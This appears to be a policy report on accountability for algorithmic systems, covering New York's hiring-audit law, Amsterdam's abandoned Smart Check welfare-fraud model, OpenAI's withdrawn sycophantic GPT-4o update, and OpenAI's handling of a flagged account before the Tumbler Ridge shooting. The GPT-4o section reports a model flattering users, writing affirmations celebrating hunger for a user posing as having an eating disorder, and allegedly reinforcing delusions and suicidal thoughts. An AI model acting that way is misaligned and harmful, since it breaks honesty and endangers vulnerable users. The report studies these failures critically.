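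Federal help has become less likely. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing rules against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. The city's audits measure disparate impact. Meanwhile, private lawsuits are testing whether a tool's vendor can be liable for discrimination (*Mobley v. Workday*) and whether candidates' scores fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*). The Act lets people see and dispute reports about themselves, so a win for the candidates could give them access to their scores, which the city's law doesn't provide.

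### The case for the law

The best argument for Local Law 144 is that outsiders had almost nothing to examine before it. Few employers would volunteer their selection rates by race and sex, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission would normally see them only after someone had complained. Gerchick and colleagues have published the audits they collected as an open dataset, with the code to extend it. Many of the audits are poor, but they showed that low impact ratios were concentrated in comparisons by race, and critics now have specific faults to correct.

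Most of those faults have practical remedies. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file each audit with the city in a standard format before using a tool, and the city to publish them all in one place. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight employers say they give the result. That would remove most of the ambiguity about missing audits. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they admit any number would be arbitrary. A minimum would make the audit matter more, but it would also give employers another reason to choose favourable data.

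The law may also have effects inside companies that researchers can't easily see. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is that employers have to pause, measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fairly its recruiters choose candidates, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

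The published audits have already been used in enforcement. Researchers at Cornell and the ACLU compiled lists of companies from them, and the 32 companies that the department reviewed came from those lists. The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same 32 companies again.

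## Amsterdam's trial of a welfare-fraud model

The city of Amsterdam gave up Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model that scored welfare applicants, because it couldn't show that the model did not discriminate. A New York employer, by contrast, may keep using a hiring tool after publishing a bad impact ratio. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and tried it on real applicants in 2023. MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, later examined the project together. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of their main article, is the fullest account of the project.

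### What the model was for

When an Amsterdam resident applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and, if something looks wrong, refers it to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records and summon the applicant to city hall, and they sometimes visit the person's home unannounced. Payments may be delayed during the investigation. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In those cases, he said, the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

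Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. It gave each application a risk score, and applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since recipients have to repay any overpayment. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the project's aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

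When Smart Check flagged an application, one employee checked whether it needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, decided whether to refuse it, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register.

### The childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. According to *AI Debris* (2026), a parliamentary committee concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families and had often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. The Pulitzer Center article gives a figure of nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The national government resigned over the affair in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) treats the discriminatory algorithm as one cause of the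 scandal among others.

In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful on human rights grounds, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes. Amsterdam itself had used a Fraud Scorecard that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. City officials concluded from such warnings that they needed a much more careful model, but the welfare recipients they consulted did not want the city to use any model.

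### Fifteen inputs and 3,400 old cases

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a contribution from each input, so that staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided inputs such as postcodes that could stand in for ethnicity. These exclusions were sensible, but other inputs can still carry the same information, as happened with Meta's lookalike tool.

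The training data were a bigger problem. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, it could learn to repeat those mistakes. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads a University of Amsterdam laboratory that the city consulted, raised this concern. The city also admitted that its staff had used some subjective judgement in labelling cases "investigation worthy".

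More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A model trained on such data is likely to flag far too many people.

### Which mistakes to share equally

The city defined fairness as an equal false positive share:

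false positive share = people wrongly flagged in the group ÷ everyone in the group

The more familiar false positive rate divides the same number by only the number of group members whose applications had nothing wrong with them. Lighthouse Reports calculated both rates and two other measures for the city's first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
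| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong, on which it looks biased against Dutch applicants. The city rejected that measure as too concerned with the efficiency of the predictions. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

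Its choice also had a practical advantage, because a city can calculate a false positive share by investigating only the people it flags. For a false positive rate, it must also find out how many of the people it didn't flag had nothing wrong with their applications.

But even when the false positive share is equal, blameless applicants in one group can be more likely to be flagged than those in another. The figures in the table imply that 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and about 40 per cent of the non-Dutch ones had nothing worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of all applicants in each group, it would have met the city's standard perfectly, but a blameless applicant would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged if non-Dutch and a 26 per cent chance if Dutch.

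### The first model and the repair

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch people than Dutch people, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

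The city then measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which public bodies rarely do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To repair the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others. Suppose the records contain 100 people with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 with Western ones, 45 of them investigation-worthy. If each of the 60 counts as 0.875 of a case and each of the 45 as about 1.17, both groups have 52.5 investigation-worthy cases. The scientists adjust the remaining cases in the opposite direction, so each group still adds up to 100. The model then learns from data in which nationality is unrelated to whether a case is investigation-worthy.

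The city's real weights followed this pattern, and on the test data they made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationalities almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

The city did not try to correct any other bias. The model had already been more likely to flag blameless full-time parents than blameless non-parents, and reweighting widened that gap. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of wrong flags also grew. A more accurate model could improve on several metrics at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

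The city had reason to be cautious about the repair. A researcher named Goedhart had finished a study of fairness methods at the City of Amsterdam in October 2020. In *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, published by the Dutch statistics office (CBS), she concluded that the formulas "don't always deliver on their promises".

### Reviewers, advisers and recipients

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city also carried out impact assessments on privacy and human rights. It wrote in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. The city had yet to test either claim on live cases in the pilot.

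Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, was not persuaded. He wrote to officials that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, and that correcting for migrant women could hide a problem for those in certain postcodes. A test on a few thousand people cannot check every such combination, because the groups soon become too small.

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, an advisory panel of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff presented Smart Check to the panel in late 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the panel advised the city to stop. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory. It also argued that processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate because only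 about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

The city removed age and some other inputs and continued the project. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account, describes the panel's input as valuable, and that input did change the design. But the panel had been asking whether the city should build the model, and its advice on that question had no effect. In Bovens's terms, it could ask questions and pass judgement, but the city faced no consequences for ignoring it. In Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city accepts that decisions will sometimes go against what citizens recommend, and asks its staff to be clear from the start about what they will do with the input.

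Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the panel would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" among its members about the benefits system. He may be right, but people who depend on welfare have good reason to feel strongly about who investigates them.

Elected politicians had little say at this stage either. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said that members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had set for its launch.

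The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, citing an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly. Until a new system was ready, the city was to consult organisations that represent recipients. The published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) doesn't mention Smart Check.

### The pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model between spring and late summer 2023. Accounts differ on the exact months and, more importantly, on whether humans screened the same applications as the model. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed them too. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a direct comparison impossible. The register entry fits the Lighthouse account better, since it describes staff checking applications after the model had labelled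 them. The comparison with caseworkers therefore probably relied on their earlier record with other applicants.

The model did badly on that comparison. It was supposed to send fewer people to the investigators but sent more, while the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, as one would expect after training on data full of problem cases. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags but would not necessarily have removed the bias, which had by then changed direction.

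| Who or what did the screening | Wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model, in tests | Men, non-Dutch nationals, above all non-Western ones |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Men; little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women, Dutch nationals, applicants with children |

In the pilot, the model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man. Nobody has established why this reversed the earlier pattern. The journalists found that the city hadn't examined the results for applicants with children.

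Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests of the welfare-fraud model to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as a first, to the organisation's knowledge. The method depends on trusting the city, which also couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, it let outsiders check a great deal, and *Applied and Filtered* notes that few independent evaluations of working public-sector systems exist.

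The city's own account is more favourable. It reports on Openresearch.amsterdam that the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' version is better supported, because it rests on totals that anyone can download, whereas the city's account gives no performance figures.

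The two accounts may disagree less about bias than they seem to. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the women and 9 per cent of the men. The women's rate would be 22 per cent higher, but the gap would be only 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so chance could explain it. If wrong flags were more common and the relative difference stayed the same, the evidence of bias would be stronger. Either way, a pilot of this size was unlikely to prove that the model was fair.

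### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, De Zwart recommended ending the project. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city hadn't shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot.

His formal reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, as its own condition required. This put the burden of proof on Smart Check, which would fail if the evaluation merely left open whether it discriminated. Few systems could meet that standard, and the caseworkers certainly could not meet it either.

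De Koning and others on the team wanted to continue the pilot for about another 12 months. At its existing pace, that would have added at least 4,000 applications and roughly halved the margin of error, provided the engineers didn't change the model. But they also wanted to refine it, and each change would have meant restarting the count of applications. Meanwhile, investigators would have looked into more people the model had wrongly flagged.

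Groot Wassink also had to consider politics. He later told the council that a pilot with an enormously biased algorithm would have been "very difficult to justify", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. So the outcome was affected by his accountability to elected politicians, whom he expected to question him, and not to the recipients who had objected 20 months earlier. Council members studied the evaluation in early 2024 and agreed to his decision on 17 April.

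Stopping the trial protected future applicants from the model's mistakes, but it did nothing for people the model had already wrongly flagged, and the city's account doesn't mention any remedy for them. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague how else the city could have spent the money, for instance on more staff to meet residents in person.

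### Suspicion by score

The recipients' objection would have applied even if the pilot had gone well. Smart Check could flag applicants who had done nothing suspicious, simply because they resembled people whose applications had caused trouble before. Lighthouse Reports recorded the same complaint from human rights groups about a welfare model in Rotterdam. De Zwart doubts that a city may legitimately use past data to judge what its citizens will do, and Amnesty International opposes using AI for such decisions at all. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews government systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions.

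The panel's figure of 3 per cent gives this objection some force. Among 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. A very good model might catch 24 of them and wrongly flag only 5 per cent of the other 970, but that is still about 49 innocent people, twice the number of guilty ones. (Smart Check also looked for serious errors that weren't fraud, so its own ratio would have been better.)

The officials reply that somebody has to choose which applications to investigate, and that caseworkers choose unfairly too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that abandoning the model was also a decision to return to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant who didn't work on it, asks why anyone should hold AI to a higher standard than people.

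Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the caseworkers are biased. "But we have always said that," she told the journalists. The city council had also raised the subject, and the city responded in a letter to its request to explain how bias was prevented in handling welfare applications (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). Berkers and Chen see the caseworkers' bias as a reason to compare the model with them, but van der Vliet thinks the city should change how it treats applicants.

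In principle, the city could use a fairness metric to determine whether the model or the caseworkers were fairer. It would have both screen the same applications separately, investigate everyone either had flagged, and compare the false positive shares for each group. This would require many more than 1,600 applications, and investigators who didn't know which screener had flagged a case. The investigators' own prejudices could still affect who counted as wrongly flagged.

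But no result of that experiment would settle the recipients' objection. If the city chose applications at random, every group would have the same chance of investigation and nobody would receive a score, but by the panel's figure, 97 of every 100 investigations would involve someone who had committed no fraud. A good model would flag far fewer innocent people, but it would flag them because of whom they resembled. Whether that treats people better depends on how much weight a city gives to each harm, which can't be determined from the share of false positives.

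De Zwart suggested using the technology to look for residents who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Someone wrongly flagged by that model would get an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit, so the same error rates would matter much less.

Bodaar said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again. It has not given up algorithms elsewhere. In a letter written the month before the pilot's cancellation, the city said that doing without algorithms altogether was neither possible nor desirable, and gave automated parking checks as an example (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). The city also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

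## OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, after encouraging test results, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Four days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered people. OpenAI explained itself briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April, and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had found the first post thin, compared the second to a good post-mortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

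### The rule against flattery

A sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. It can be as mild as undeserved praise for a poem or as serious as encouragement of something dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it wrote.

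OpenAI already had a written rule against flattery. Its Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave, and the version dated 11 April 2025 has a section called "Don't be sycophantic". OpenAI (2025) wrote there that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". The facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model shouldn't change its position just to agree. When people show it their work, it should give constructive criticism. In one example, a reply breaks the rule by praising a haiku without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables. The Spec also forbids white lies, such as assuring someone who has cheated on a girlfriend that she will forgive them.

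The rule is a default that users can switch off, but only by asking explicitly. A user can ask to receive only encouragement, but enjoying praise does not count as asking.

The update therefore broke OpenAI's own policy. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites the update as an example of how far a model can depart from them. But OpenAI had written in the Spec that its released models did not yet fully reflect the document, which made it hard to enforce as a promise.

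### Honesty and care

Suppose a woman describes a weak business plan, and ChatGPT tells her it is brilliant and worth her savings. If the model praises men's weak plans just as warmly, it passes every group fairness metric, and if it praises all similar plans, it also passes the test of individual fairness. Transparency doesn't help her much, because she may know that she is talking to a machine, and have read about its limits, and still believe the praise.

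When ChatGPT flatters a user, it fails to be honest with her. If she is also in distress, it fails to take care of her. The principles of fairness, accountability and transparency leave out both duties, although accountability can apply to any standard. The OECD makes organisations accountable for a system's "proper functioning", but someone has to decide that flattery is improper, as OpenAI had done in its Model Spec. NIST's question about human flourishing is more relevant, though there is no settled way to measure flourishing.

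### The training change

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text, then trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Spec and whether users like it.

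The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the model can give the woman with the business plan either a candid reply or a flattering one. The main signal favours the candid reply, but users' approval favours the flattering one.

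| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| User approval | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if approval counts for 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Total if approval counts for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The training still rewards candour when approval has a weight of 30 per cent, but it rewards flattery at 40 per cent. Engineers who tested a small increase in that weight might see no harm, and a second small increase could then reverse the result. OpenAI has not published the reward weights it used.

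Using the ratings this way is also hard to reconcile with the Spec. A thumbs-up for a flattering answer is at most a hint that someone likes flattery, and under the Spec such hints can't override the rule. The training made flattery the default for all users on the basis of hints from some.

### What the tests missed

Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran it through sets of prepared questions, which it calls offline evaluations. It also ran safety tests, had in-house experts try the model, and conducted an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's.

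The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, and a model can flatter users who have no bad intent. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had yet produced a test that an update had to pass.

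The only warning came from the experts, some of whom said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI followed the favourable numbers despite the experts' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison considered this decision the company's biggest mistake.

Before deciding whether to launch, OpenAI could have asked the experts to find the replies that bothered them and spent a few days testing for the pattern. "Slightly off" is a vague complaint, and a company that stopped for every vague complaint would release very little. But OpenAI had no equivalent of the bank's threshold to determine when an expert's bad feeling should trigger an investigation.

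### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained that the model had become overly flattering. The company monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives with each conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that the earlier version, which a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted, contained the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". Changing a prompt is quick because it needs no retraining, but OpenAI later acknowledged that the prompt affects a model's answers less than training does.

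On Monday OpenAI started a rollback, replacing the new version with an earlier one. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. A rollback is a good emergency measure because nobody has to understand the fault first, but it also brings back any faults in the earlier version. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI had intended to retire it the previous August.

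### Why approval can hide the fault

Users who give a flattering response a thumbs-up usually do so straight away, before they have, say, shown the business plan it praised to a bank or spent any money on it. In its first post, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

The A/B test could not correct this because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then tested it partly by counting them. If users give higher ratings to flattering answers, a more flattering model does better in both training and testing, and the two results appear to confirm each other. Monitoring for a drop in approval would not have detected the problem.

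Average approval ratings can also hide serious harm to a small number of users. Suppose 100,000 people try a new version and approval rises from 80 to 82 per cent, which means 2,000 more satisfied people. If the model also encourages 50 people in a dangerous delusion, the average barely changes even if all 50 give it a thumbs-down, and some of them will probably give it a thumbs-up.

The public complaints were also user feedback, but people could post the model's actual replies. Anyone reading a stranger's conversation can see that the praise is absurd, partly because they aren't the one being praised.

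There is some evidence that users don't always reward flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people use either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Those given the sycophantic chatbot rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. The differences are tiny, but the economists suggest that companies may already supply about as much flattery as users like. However, their chatbot was only instructed to be sycophantic, not trained to please users. Training on ratings would favour whichever kinds of flattery people do like, so it could still produce an overly flattering model.

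### OpenAI's promises

In its first post, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, use training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and let more people test updates before release. It also planned to offer a choice of personalities. Long-term satisfaction is a better indicator than an instant rating, but a person can stay satisfied with a false belief for years.

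OpenAI made firmer commitments in its second post. It would treat behavioural problems, including those of deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the concerns were based on experts' impressions and A/B test results looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes run a trial with volunteers before release. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

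OpenAI kept at least some of these promises. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, included a sycophancy test on prepared conversations, where lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the longer-reasoning version 0.040. OpenAI had also scored answers for sycophancy during training and rewarded the model for avoiding it. If the test used the same scoring method, it shared any blind spots with the training, as the A/B test had. The results from real conversations are therefore more persuasive. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users.

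Some users found GPT-5 too formal, so OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier". The announcement, quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's forum, described the changes as subtle and reported no rise in sycophancy on internal tests. OpenAI had evidently learned to announce small changes and to test for sycophancy. Testing was warranted, since a paper published in Nature in April 2026, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), found that training models to be warm can make them more sycophantic.

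Later tests focused on the people most at risk. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports 65 to 80 per cent fewer unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations after the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It gives no separate score for sycophancy, so outsiders can't compare its results with the earlier sycophancy scores, the first of which was 0.145.

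One of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, did significantly worse than its predecessor on the self-harm test. OpenAI released it anyway, reporting that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies. This resembles the decision of April 2025, but this time OpenAI checked the trials for bad replies as well as user satisfaction. The test's simulated conversations were also deliberately harder than normal use. But a trial can easily miss an increase in something rare, and OpenAI said it would keep monitoring the model after release to investigate why the test and the trials disagreed.

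### Measurements by others

Researchers outside OpenAI measure sycophancy in several ways. The first four measures in the table appear in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) or *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026).

| Measure | What the researchers do | What they count |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues' test | State an opinion in the question | Answers that repeat the opinion |
| SycEval | Dispute a correct answer, more forcefully each time | Switches to a wrong answer |
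| SYCON Bench | Keep up the pressure over a long conversation | How soon and how often the model changes position |
| ELEPHANT | Look for validation of the user's self-image | Excessive validation |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Present a decision with the user leaning each way | Arguments for the user's side and against it |

A model could do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might stick to a correct sum however often a user objects, but still tell a bully that he behaved admirably.

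Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading ones of September 2026. For each of 30 decisions, one message came from a user who leaned one way and another from a user who leaned the other. A model that favoured one option would support one user and oppose the other, so its preference would cancel out. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, and there has been no significant trend since 2024. OpenAI's reported improvement could still be real, because the company compared two of its own models on a different kind of conversation.

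The same researchers tested whether this does harm. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger, and said beforehand which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for their side than against it. But talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted the reverse. The most likely explanation is that people learned something from the chatbot and discounted its flattery because they expected it.

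This is good evidence that ordinary sycophancy does less harm to everyday decisions than many people fear. It is less reassuring about the April update, because people can only discount the amount of flattery they are used to. In the experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot did much less to bring people closer together than the less sycophantic one, and had no clear effect compared with no chat. The experiment also didn't cover people in a crisis who talk to a chatbot for weeks.

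### Who answered to whom

OpenAI corrected the model within days, but it largely decided for itself how to answer to users. It had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. One user complained on the company's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, "There's no accountability. A twitter post is not sufficient."

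The second post answered part of that complaint by explaining the decision and admitting that it was wrong. But OpenAI chose which questions to answer. It did not publish the test scores, the experts' comments or an estimate of how many people had received harmful replies. Users and journalists could ask for these but could not make the company respond. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI gave an explanation, but there was no forum that could impose consequences.

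Neither post mentions contacting the people who used the model that weekend, or any remedy for those it harmed. Searching private conversations for bad advice would have raised privacy concerns. But OpenAI could have put a notice in ChatGPT telling everyone who had used the update to treat its advice with caution, without searching any conversations.

Some users and families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025, according to Remember Who Did What, a Japanese register of corporate incidents that cites the Associated Press. The suits were filed on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them.

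MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate 12 cases and put them on hold until a trial judge took over. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the allegations, which include that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. They concern GPT-4o in general, which ChatGPT offered for 21 months, so a ruling against OpenAI would not necessarily apply to the flattering version offered for a few days in April.

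In a related complaint from May 2026, Paul Hebert, who founded a group for people recovering from dependence on AI, alleges that OpenAI ignored four suicide notifications in 2025, Tech Observer reports. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October. Many of the claims in those suits resemble earlier ones against Meta. Unlike the users on the forum, plaintiffs can ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over internal documents, which might include what its testers wrote.

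## OpenAI's handling of a flagged user before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged a ChatGPT account for messages about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and the company closed it without telling the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The monitoring system had worked and staff had responded, so the debate since then has been about what a company owes to outsiders once it has detected a danger.

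### From flag to ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for violent users. Software searches conversations for signs of a violation. Trained staff read the flagged messages and those around them, then dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on. Investigators assess the few most worrying cases against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

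The 2025 case went through similar stages. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that reviewers had considered both banning it and referring it to the police. According to court documents cited in NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026), the account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026).

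The parties dispute who made the final decision. The husband of an educational assistant who died in the attack alleges that OpenAI's investigators recommended a referral and that the company twice rejected it, as EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports. British Columbia's government, relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies both that Altman was involved and that concern for its valuation or public image affected the decision.

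OpenAI could ban the user without calling the police because the two responses had different thresholds. A ban required only a violation of its usage policies, while a referral required evidence of a coming attack. A ban also does little to prevent violence, since it removes access to the chatbot but not the intention or the guns. Even the loss of access didn't last long, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account, on the same device according to the court documents. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary admitted that the company found the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

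### "Credible and imminent"

O'Leary wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral in June 2025. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes the threshold as a "credible or imminent plan". A credible plan with no date would meet The Standard's wording but not O'Leary's. O'Leary's signed letter is the better evidence, and it fits OpenAI's earlier public policy, which required "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.

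The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that no attack was imminent. If so, the rule was at fault, because it didn't call for telling the police about a danger unless it was imminent.

OpenAI has since loosened the rule. A referral still requires an imminent and credible risk, but OpenAI no longer requires the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

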